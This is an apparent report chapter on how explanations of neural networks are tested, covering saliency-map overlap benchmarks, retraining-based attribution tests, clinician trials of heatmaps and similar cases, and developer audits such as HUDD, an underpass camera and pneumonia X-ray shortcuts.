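Medical researchers often compare saliency maps with outlines that doctors drew around signs of disease. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022, using radiologists' marks. A common measure divides the area that the highlighted region and the outline share by the total area they cover. If the highlighted region has 100 pixels, the outline has 80 and they share 40, the overlap is 40/140, or 0.29. Some studies only check whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. A random pixel would pass this check 30% of the time if the outline covered 30% of the image, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing the outline's size.

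These benchmarks measure *localisation*, i.e. whether the map highlights the place a radiologist would point to. This is a form of plausibility. The radiologist knows where the disease is, but not which pixels the network used. If a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and has an overlap of 0 with the diseased area. A map that traces the edges of the lung could score much better without describing the network.

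Low overlap doesn't prove a fault either. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, doctors compare its width with the width of the chest. A network that does the same needs the edges of the chest, which lie outside an outline of the heart, so its map would score low on overlap even though its reasoning is sound.

An outline can test an explanation's faithfulness only if the network couldn't have found the answer from anything outside it. Yona and Greenfeld came close to this by using pairs of objects in which only one determined the label. Real X-rays contain many other clues, including tags and differences between scanners. High overlap between the explanation and the outline can still help a clinician find a lesion, but a manufacturer can't use it as evidence of why the network gave its output.

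### Retraining without the supporting examples

For training examples, retraining is the most direct test. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) used two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and judging whether one sentence followed from another. For each of 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training texts that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded the change in the probability of its original answer. A larger drop means the method found examples that mattered more.

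| Method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Embedding distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Embedding cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
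| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

With 500 texts removed, every method did far better than chance. With 50 removed, the influence function did no better than chance on the sentence pairs, given that random results varied by about 0.02. Simple resemblance was surprisingly competitive, although it isn't meant to measure influence. The researchers applied the gradient methods only to the last layer, so versions that cover the whole network might do better.

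Deleting a whole group also gives an advantage to methods that find duplicates. In the braking example, a search by resemblance would return all forty near-identical frames of one person, and removing them would delete the entire scene. A method that picked the best frame from each of forty scenes would leave thirty-nine near-copies of each in place. The test would favour the first list, even if the second gave the developer a better understanding of what the network had learned.

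Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested the methods on a known shortcut, using cases where the network wrongly decided that one sentence followed from another because the two shared many words. For these cases, a method should retrieve training pairs that also share many words. The average overlap was 0.40 for random pairs, 0.43 for the top result of the influence function, 0.55 for the gradient cosine and 0.56 for embedding distance. Badly fitted examples again tended to dominate the influence function's lists, a problem that the gradient cosine avoids.

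Basu, Pope and Feizi warned in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. This is partly because, as Bae and colleagues later found, influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

In 2021, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that take less computation and don't involve deleting examples. The first applies the scrambling test to the ranking of training examples. The second requires the top example to belong to the same class as the test image. The third merges several classes into one before training and checks whether the top example still comes from the same original class as the test image. For instance, if adults and children are both labelled "pedestrian", the top example for an image of a child should also show a child. Bacha and George report that the gradient cosine met these requirements best, which is one reason they chose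 it for their maps of training images.

The last two tests measure whether the examples make sense to a person, so an accurate list can fail them. Koh and Liang's dog photographs helped a network recognise a fish, but they would fail the second test. A list can also pass for the wrong reason. When Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts, the share of top examples from the correct class rose. They warn that this could give a developer false confidence in a faulty network.

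Most recent work uses the *linear datamodelling score* instead. Researchers train networks on many random subsets *S<sub>j</sub>* of the training data. For each subset, they add up the attributions *τ<sub>i</sub>* of the examples in it and compare the total with the real output *f<sub>j</sub>* of the retrained network:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{rank\ correlation}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i,\ f_j\Big) \quad \text{over all subsets } j$$

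They then average the result over many test images. A score of 1 means that the attributions put all the subsets in the right order, but the sizes of the effects can still be wrong. The three points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) show this. The influence function gives the last point an attribution of 0.44 for the prediction at *x* = 2, and each of the others −0.22. The table compares the totals with the real predictions after fitting the line to each pair:

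| Training subset | Total attribution | Real prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | −0.44 | 2.00 |
| First (1, 1) and (2, 4) | 0.22 | 3.60 |
| Second (1, 1) and (2, 4) | 0.22 | 3.60 |

The order is perfect, so the score is 1, but the influence function underestimates the effect of removing (2, 4) by a factor of three.

The best recent scores of this kind are close to 1. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, whereas Bae and colleagues found near-zero correlations between influence functions and retraining from scratch. The experiments used different networks and removed different amounts of data, so the two figures don't measure the improvement precisely. But researchers can now predict well how removing training data will affect a small image network, provided they can repeat its training run exactly.

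This success may not extend to the single frame with a wheelchair user. MAGIC's score comes from removing a random 1% of the data, so any particular frame is missing from only about one subset in a hundred, and an error in its attribution would hardly lower the score. To check that attribution, the developer has to retrain repeatedly without the frame. If the pedestrian score varies by about 0.05 from one training run to the next, ten runs with the frame and ten without would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.06.

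## Trials with people who use the displays

A display can pass all of these tests and still not help anyone. To find out whether a display helps, researchers give people the same cases and the same advice with different displays, then compare their decisions. Nearly all of these trials are in medicine. A few directly compare highlighting regions with showing similar cases, and more test whether doctors decide better when a heatmap accompanies a network's output.

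### Highlighted regions or similar cases

The largest direct comparison involved 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. It appeared in 2024 in *Radiology*, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarises it in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and after each one saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system. Six of the eight diagnoses were correct. One group also saw a box around the suspicious area. The other saw an X-ray of an earlier patient with the same diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two images similar.

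In fact there was no AI system. Radiologists had prepared the diagnoses, drawn the boxes and picked the comparison images.

| | Box around the area | Similar X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice, correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on the advice, wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

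When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes were clearly more accurate. They gained most on findings that are easy to overlook, probably because an image of another patient's broken rib doesn't show where to look for the current patient's. Of those with a box, 64% recognised a broken rib, compared with 46% of those shown a similar X-ray. For a pneumonia in the upper right lung, the figures were 94% and 96%.

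When the advice was wrong, both groups did badly. The 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, since only 429 readings came with wrong advice. The researchers also measured reliance on the advice by how quickly each physician's final diagnosis came to agree with it. Physicians with boxes agreed faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. The two groups gave similar ratings for the usefulness of the advice and for their own confidence, so the physicians with boxes didn't seem to notice this effect.

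Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found an advantage for examples instead. They asked 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from a photograph and a short case history whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection. One group saw a prediction with a bar chart showing how much each of four visible signs, such as redness and pus, contributed to it. A second saw the prediction with four earlier photographs, two with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite one. A third saw figures for the system's accuracy.

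Participants agreed with the prediction in 76% of cases when shown examples, 63% when shown the bar chart and 69% when shown the accuracy figures. The system was a mock-up whose predictions were always correct, so participants' accuracy necessarily rose with agreement. The advantage of examples over the bar chart came almost entirely from healthy patients. Participants shown examples correctly cleared 90% of healthy patients, compared with 65% for those shown the bar chart, and recognised 62% of infections, compared with 60%. Each participant judged only two infected and two healthy patients with the system's help.

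The two trials' results don't necessarily conflict, because their displays differed in more than whether they showed examples or highlighted features. A box marks a place on the image, which a bar chart of four signs doesn't do. The X-ray physicians saw one similar case, while the strep group also saw two cases with the opposite diagnosis. Clinicians may find it easier to rule out an infection when they can compare an inflamed throat with an infected one. Neither trial shows that examples are generally better or worse than highlighted features.

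### What heatmaps add to the advice

In the X-ray trial, every physician who saw the advice also saw a display. The trial therefore can't show whether the boxes helped more than the diagnosis alone, or whether the comparison images hindered physicians. Trials of heatmaps often compare advice with a heatmap to advice alone.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, reports a 2024 trial by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Only the gain from the prediction was significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the maps added about 7 correct readings out of 875. Some surgeons changed their minds after seeing the maps, but 31%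 of those changes were wrong.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a more informative display. Their network detects features that dermatologists use, such as thick branched lines, and classifies a lesion as melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The display names these features and uses Grad-CAM to outline where the network found each one, so clinicians don't have to guess what a highlighted region means.

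In the study's three phases, clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions first without the network's help, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The table shows their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles.

| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
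| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the network, all images | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the network when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanation again added less than one point, which could be chance. Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the explanation, 34 did worse and 30 did equally well. Those who rarely examined skin under a dermatoscope were the most accurate group when they saw only the system's diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice may have contributed to these changes.

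Other trials had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes one in which colour-coded maps did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer were less accurate with increasingly detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour, than with the simplest advice. Two studies found improvements, but they had only nine and four participants.

One possible reason is that a heatmap often highlights something the doctor has already found. A dermatologist can see where the mole is in a photograph, and a neurosurgeon can usually see the tumour. The boxes in the X-ray trial helped most when the physician might have missed the finding. If this is right, highlighting should help more with finding something than with judging something in plain view, but these trials were not designed to test that.

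### When the advice is wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting advice that one should have rejected. Researchers also call it *automation bias* when the advice comes from a machine. To measure it, a trial has to include wrong advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, a person's overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1 - p)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *A*<sub>correct</sub> and *A*<sub>wrong</sub> are the person's accuracy with correct and with wrong advice. In the X-ray trial *p* was 0.75, which gives 75.5% for boxes and 70.5% for similar images. In the strep throat trial *p* was 1, so *A*<sub>wrong</sub> had no effect on the result. Such a trial favours anything that makes people agree more often, even a meaningless green tick next to every prediction.

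The average can also hide the most serious errors. One patient in the X-ray trial had a collapsed lung, which 97% of physicians in each group diagnosed when the advice was correct. When the advice was pneumonia instead, neither display prevented most physicians from missing it, and only 26% of those shown a similar image and 27% of those shown a box made the correct diagnosis. The trial had no group without advice, but it is hard to believe that three-quarters of physicians would have missed the collapsed lung on their own, since nearly all of them recognised it with correct advice.

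Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found that clinicians were similarly willing to agree with a model. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed predictions of whether ten COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The first five predictions were correct and the last five were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be wrong. The predictions came with SHAP values, a small decision tree and a probabilistic model meant to be readable without further explanation. On average, the clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions. If this average covers all ten patients equally, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions.

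This doesn't prove that the explanations caused over-reliance, because nobody saw the predictions without them. The five correct predictions may also have made clinicians less suspicious of the rest. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital's decision. The models were also not neural networks, although SHAP produces the same kind of display for those.

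A stricter test uses a network with a known shortcut and shows users a map that reveals it. Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), a trial with 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One reported pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the disease.

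Without any advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant. Advice from an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The strange heatmaps should have been a warning, but most clinicians who were misled by the biased advice alone were apparently also misled by it when it came with heatmaps. A supervisor could likewise miss the warning in a heatmap that highlights a pedestrian's shadow.

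Ud Din and colleagues cite two further experiments that they left out of their main count. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In the other, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

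Changing how people work with the advice may help more than adding a picture. One study in the review showed ten clinicians the evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the quality of the advice. Another gave 16 readers similar cases to compare instead of a heatmap over the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases forces people to think, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This explanation is plausible, but the studies are small. Using examples also doesn't make a display safe by itself. In a study with six clinicians, prototypes and scores for individual image features raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

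### Reported trust and measured performance

Ud Din and colleagues sorted their studies by what each one measured and whether the explanations had a positive effect. The table includes only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
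| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

It is hard to conclude that the displays improve decisions, although the figures for decisions look almost as good as those for trust. The review's positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction rather than the maps. Counting studies also gives a trial with four doctors the same weight as one with 35. The median study had ten participants, and the review rates only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Most of the better heatmap studies found that doctors liked the heatmaps but did not become more accurate.

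The review is more favourable to examples than to heatmaps. However, its strongest study of examples tested 118 people without medical expertise and measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction. The examples were artificial images generated to show what would change the prediction, not cases from the training data. The study is therefore weak support for showing retrieved training examples to a radiologist.

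Trust is also an ambiguous goal. If a system is wrong more often than its users think, a display that increases their trust makes the situation worse. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, illustrate the problem. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five high-risk patients and a neural network's prediction that each would deteriorate. Every participant saw three kinds of explanation:

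- Feature attributions, computed with integrated gradients
- Counterfactuals, which show how the measurements would have to change to bring the risk below a threshold
- Rules, which state conditions that are enough to keep the predicted risk high

On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the predictions. The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main display in clinical systems.

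The ratings show what clinicians like, but not whether the explanations would improve their decisions. The cases were synthetic and had no real outcomes, so participants' judgments could not be checked for accuracy. The only behavioural measure was whether participants changed their ranking of the five most important signs of risk. On average they changed 0.81 positions after seeing attributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. These changes show that the explanations influenced participants, which is helpful only if the explanations are right. The comparison also somewhat favoured attributions, because the attribution display included every feature shown in the other two.

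Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted several kinds of explanation together, which gives some support for joint displays. Most also wanted only the few most important features. A product that shows a heatmap, several training images and a heatmap over each of those images would have to reconcile these two preferences.

Reported trust and behaviour sometimes move in opposite directions. In the strep throat trial, participants rated their trust in the system with the bar chart at 4.62 out of 7 and in the Centor score, a standard checklist, at 4.95. Yet they agreed with the system in 63% of cases and with the checklist in 42%. Gomez and colleagues see a mismatch between clinicians' feelings and actions. But part of this mismatch may come from how they counted agreement. For infected patients, the checklist gave a probability of infection of 11% to 17%, and a clinician who sensibly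 concluded that the patient probably had no infection was counted as disagreeing with it.

The follow-up decisions fit the reported trust better. Participants wanted a laboratory test for 51% of the healthy patients with the bar chart, compared with 30% with the checklist. They accepted the system's answer but wanted it checked. For a product with a human in the loop, such requests may be a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, because they show whether people are willing to rely on the system's answer without a further check.

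People also misjudge how well they understand a display. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a system's outputs. So if a manufacturer reports only that users found the heatmaps clear and trustworthy, it hasn't shown that those users read the heatmaps correctly.

### Why these trials don't test faithfulness

A well-designed trial can show that a display changes decisions. If the trial randomly assigns who sees the display and gives everyone the same cases and advice, a difference between the groups must come from the display or from chance. But the trial doesn't show why the display helped. The X-ray trial used no network, so its boxes didn't explain a network's predictions. They were useful because radiologists had drawn them in sensible places. If a real network had relied on a hospital tag, a faithful display would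 have marked the tag instead.

The evidence on examples has the same problem, because in both direct comparisons people had chosen the similar images by hand. Methods that search a network's training data might have returned poorly matched or puzzling images. Of the 51 studies in the review, two used influence functions and two used ProtoPNet, while 20 used Grad-CAM. There is therefore very little evidence of how doctors respond to the training examples that a real network would retrieve.

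Trials with real heatmaps don't solve this problem either. If Grad-CAM had improved melanoma diagnosis, it could have done so by describing the network accurately or by drawing attention to the edge of the mole, where a doctor should look anyway. In Chanda and colleagues' study, trust was slightly higher when the network listed the same features as the clinician had (a correlation of 0.087). People may trust an explanation because it agrees with them and so seems plausible.

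A trial could separate these effects with a placebo. Both groups would get the same predictions, but one would see maps from the trained network and the other would see equally neat maps from a network with scrambled parameters. If the groups did equally well, the benefit could not come from the maps' faithfulness. The trial would have to include wrong predictions, because that is when users need a faithful map. None of the trials described here used such a control.

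Even if a display in a clinical product benefits patients, the reason it helps matters once the product changes. A box that helps because it marks the right place will mislead people if a new version of the network marks the wrong place. A trial of the old version would not detect this, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the trial with the new version or test the new maps separately.

Most trials also measure only the doctor's answer. According to Ud Din and colleagues, only four of the 51 studies took place in or close to real clinical work, and none measured what happened to patients or followed doctors long enough to see whether they learned when to distrust the system. After a year of using a display, a radiologist may ignore it or may have learned which heatmaps go with errors, and a trial with eight cases on a website can't show which.

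### Drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and developers

There is no comparable body of trials with drivers, pilots or air traffic controllers. Physicians in the X-ray trial spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice, far longer than a driver has in an emergency. The driver could at most look at a display afterwards to understand why the car had braked. It would take a different kind of trial to find out whether this would make drivers trust the car too much or too little.

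The medical results may be more relevant to someone who supervises a system and has time to think, such as a remote operator or an air traffic controller who sees a suggested route some minutes before two aircraft meet. Like the radiologist, this person receives a recommendation and a reason for it, and can overrule it. It would be prudent to expect the same over-reliance until a trial shows otherwise. The trial would need realistic time pressure and advice that is only rarely wrong, because people who see an error in every fourth case will be more alert than those who see one a month.

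Developers have the most to gain from both displays, but the evidence for this group is also limited. In the small study that comes closest, graduate students searched for planted words in film reviews and did best with a joint display. That result is encouraging, but it may not extend to images, because a shadow or a slight blur is harder to name than a word in a review.

The failures in the medical trials don't show that developers would fail too. A developer, unlike a doctor, can test the network, so the display only has to suggest the right experiment. A useful trial would give two groups of engineers the same network with planted faults and the usual tools, and give one group the two displays as well. It would then compare how many faults each group found and how many hours each spent on faults that didn't exist.

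## Reports from product development and audits

Without a trial of this kind, the best evidence about developers comes from teams that used the displays on networks they were building or auditing. The most useful reports describe what the team inferred from the display, how somebody checked it and what changed afterwards, but few cover all three.

### Sorting a gaze network's errors

IEE, a car-parts supplier in Luxembourg, develops cameras that monitor the driver. One of its networks sorts the driver's gaze into eight directions. It misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 simulated test images (4%). Looking for patterns by examining a saliency map for each error would take an engineer a long time, and she could easily miss a rare cause.

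Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, worked with IEE on a method that sorts the errors first. They call it *HUDD*, for heatmap-based unsupervised debugging. It works as follows:

1. For every test image that the network got wrong, software uses LRP to compute relevance scores for the units inside each layer. In AlexNet's eighth layer, this "internal heatmap" has 169 × 256 values.
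2. The software measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merges similar images into clusters. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
3. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common.
4. The engineers collect or simulate a large set of new images, which they don't label yet.
5. The software picks the new images whose heatmaps are closest to those in a cluster. It picks about 30% as many as the cluster contains, which came to 1,615 images for the gaze network.
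6. The engineers label only these images. The software then duplicates some of them until every cluster has equally many, so that rare causes count as much as common ones.
7. The developers train the network further on the original data and the new images together.

The software uses heatmaps only to group errors and shows the engineer ordinary images, so she doesn't have to interpret any heatmaps.

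Some of the gaze network's clusters showed eyes with barely visible pupils, and others showed gaze angles close to the boundary between two directions. In one cluster, the eyes looked straight ahead, and the network could only give a wrong answer because it had no class for this direction. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) gives another example, from a network that classifies head poses in real photographs. One cluster showed people with their face turned left and their eyes looking right, and the training set had too few such images.

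These causes need different remedies. More training images can help with unusual poses, but a missing class requires a change to the network's outputs, and unrealistic faces require a better simulator. The engineers also have to judge how dangerous each cause is. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera that mistakes a bag in a child seat for a child. This error may happen often but only causes false alarms, whereas with a wrong gaze direction, the system could fail to detect that the driver isn't watching the road.

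Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters against the simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head or how far the eye was open. If a cluster has a single cause, its images should have similar values for at least one setting. In every cluster, at least one setting varied less than it did across all errors. This is weak evidence, because a random group of images would very often pass the same test when there are many settings, and there were 54 for the network that locates points on a face.

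A stricter test required a setting's variance within a cluster to fall by at least half, and its average to be close to a value that the researchers had listed in advance as likely to cause errors. About 87% of the gaze clusters and 88% of the head-pose clusters passed, but only 57% of those for a network that detects closed eyes did. Some of the clusters that failed had a visible feature in common, such as narrow eyes or bright teeth, that no setting recorded.

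HUDD could save engineers a lot of work. If they looked at five images per cluster, they would inspect 80 of the gaze network's 5,371 errors and 355 of the 1,554 errors made by the network that locates facial points. Fahmy and colleagues assumed the figure of five and left a user study to later work. Attaoui and colleagues report that the same group has since run a user study in which five random images per cluster were enough to identify the cause. However, those clusters came from a related method that doesn't use heatmaps.

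### How much of the improvement came from the heatmaps

Fahmy and colleagues retrained six networks with HUDD and with two simpler procedures in which engineers label the same number of randomly chosen new images. One procedure retrains the network on all of these images, and the other only on those the network gets wrong. The table shows test accuracy averaged over ten runs. Its third column gives the result of the better of the two simpler procedures.

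| Network | Before | Random choice | HUDD | Advantage of HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.43 points |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 2.08 points |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 1.40 points |
| Facial points | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 1.40 points |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 0.30 points |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 0.37 points |

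The largest accuracy gain was 30 points, for the facial-points network. Almost all of it came from having more images, since adding randomly chosen ones raised accuracy by 29 points. The developers had trained this network on six simulated faces and tested it on a different one, and the new images added two more faces.

Therefore, only the last column measures what the heatmaps contributed. HUDD did better for all six networks, but even these small differences may be too favourable. HUDD chose new images that resembled the errors on the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same set. No test image went into the training data, but HUDD had information about the test that random choice didn't. A fresh test set would show how much of the advantage remains.

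Fahmy and colleagues also compare HUDD with MODE, an earlier method that selects images for retraining without heatmaps. On the eyeglasses task, HUDD raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, while MODE's developers had reported a rise from 83% to 89%. The two teams used different network architectures, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the table. HUDD otherwise requires moderate time and effort. Clustering took between 40 minutes and 14 hours and can run overnight, but engineers first have to extend a standard network with LRP's rules.

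### Clusters without heatmaps

Three years later, Attaoui and colleagues from the same research group tested whether HUDD needs heatmaps by comparing 99 combinations of methods for describing images, simplifying the descriptions and forming clusters. Some combinations used the heatmaps from HUDD or LRP. Others used the embedding from a network unrelated to the product that had been trained to recognise everyday photographs, so their clusters depend only on what the images look like.

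To create errors with known causes, the researchers took test images that the network had classified correctly and altered them until it misclassified them. They covered faces with a mask, a hand or glasses, put unfamiliar objects on car seats, and made images noisy, blurred, dark or smaller. They mixed these images with the network's ordinary errors. A cluster's *purity* is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. If 16 of a cluster's 20 images were blurred, its purity would be 80%.

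Combinations that used an embedding network trained on everyday photographs, with no further training on images from the product, had a median purity of 80%. A group that combined HUDD, LRP and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and restore images) had a median of 65%. The best combination without heatmaps reached 95%.

Heatmaps did worse because they show which pixels influenced the network's output. For example, if one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, the output depends on different pixels in each image. HUDD may therefore put the two images in different clusters, even though blur caused both errors. Saliency maps had the same weakness when researchers planted blur as a shortcut.

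The test also put heatmaps at a disadvantage, because 24 of the 29 pairings of a network with a planted cause involved changes to the whole image. The researchers planted four such causes (noise, blur, darkness and scaling) in all six networks. They planted masks, hands and glasses only in the head-pose network, and unfamiliar objects only in the car-seat network. Heatmaps might do better with causes confined to one place, such as a shadow on the road.

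Still, a developer who wants to know when her network fails should probably start with the simpler clusters of failed images. The clusters don't describe the network's reasoning, and they can mislead her if the images share a feature that doesn't cause the failures. For example, if most of them show a red car on a wet road, the cause may be the car or the road. She can test this by changing one and keeping the other, as she would also have to do with a heatmap.

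Rare causes are harder to find with any of these methods. Attaoui and colleagues counted a cause as found if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. They repeated the test with eight of the best combinations, varying the number of images per cause. The most reliable combination found every cause that was common among the errors but only 85% of the less common ones. The other seven found 34% to 82% of the less common causes. A rare cause can be the most dangerous one, so a manufacturer can't treat the clusters as a complete list of hazards.

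### Puddles in an underpass

In *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021) tried saliency maps on a simpler system than SMIRK, the braking demonstrator their group published later. They used a fixed camera that had been installed to detect graffiti in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. They trained a small network on images from 90 minutes of daytime video to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, people walking dogs and an empty tunnel. The network classified 80% of 110 daytime test images correctly.

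At night, the network classified a pedestrian at the far end of the tunnel as a cyclist with 93% confidence. Grad-CAM highlighted the whole length of the kerb. The researchers then found that several training images of cyclists showed a dark puddle along the kerb, often with the cyclist far away and hard to see. They concluded that the network had probably mistaken the sharp shadows at night for water.

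This example shows how the two displays complement each other. The map of the new image left the researchers with a question they could answer only by looking at the training images. They searched these by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred images but not for 100,000. Training feature attribution could in principle have found the puddles directly.

The puddle explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a test of it. The researchers could have painted a puddle into an image of a pedestrian, or removed the puddles from the training images and retrained the network. Either test could have distinguished this explanation from others. For instance, the network may have learned that a tunnel with a tiny figure at the far end usually contains a cyclist.

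Other maps gave no clear explanation. When the researchers averaged the maps of all test images, the top right corner and a spot high on the left wall were hot. They searched the training images for a reason and found none. They took these hot areas as another sign of bias in the data, but the areas could also be an artefact of Grad-CAM's coarse grid. In another case, the network recognised a pedestrian with 99% confidence although no hot pixels lay on the person.

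Borg and colleagues proposed to turn this last observation into an automatic test that would compare each map with a box drawn around the person and fail if the hot region lay outside the box. They planned to extend the idea to detectors and to an emergency braking system in a simulator.

The proposal has the same weaknesses as comparing maps with radiologists' outlines. A network could even pass by using the part of a person's shadow that falls inside the box, at the feet. The test would help choose which images an engineer should look at, but a pass would not be evidence that the network detects people.

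### What testing revealed in SMIRK

In the SMIRK paper, published a year later, Borg and colleagues report the problems below, which they found through ordinary tests without displaying training examples or salient input features.

In one case, the developers plotted the scores from a check for unfamiliar images against each object's distance from the car. The check is supposed to reject objects such as cylinders, but at close range its scores didn't reliably separate them from people. The developers attribute this to the training data, in which most pedestrians are far away. They decided to apply the check only to objects at least 10 metres away.

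The developers also broke down the pedestrian network's errors by type of pedestrian. It made relatively many errors on children, mainly those far from the car, where a child covers only a few pixels. In earlier experiments, the developers had changed the training data and found that the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes only if the data included images of cylinders. This is stronger evidence than a high attribution for a cylinder would have been.

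In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the car always started braking at the first possible moment and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit him at almost full speed, although the network had detected him immediately. A saliency map would have shown an engineer a correct detection. The short distance caused the collision, and a better network could not have prevented it.

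### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Researchers discovered the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging through audits. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, so a network could do well just by identifying where an X-ray came from.

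Performance here is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives 0.86. The network reached 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on images from a third.

To see how the pneumonia network might recognise the hospital, the researchers trained a second network only to identify the hospital. It was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal marker that technicians place next to the patient. The heatmaps show that the marker reveals the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it, because they explain only the second network.

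The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at the first two hospitals, the network performed as well on images from the third as on new images from the first two. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one of the first two improved performance on images from those two but not on images from the third. This confirmed that the difference in prevalence encouraged the shortcut, whichever part of the image the network used to identify the hospital.

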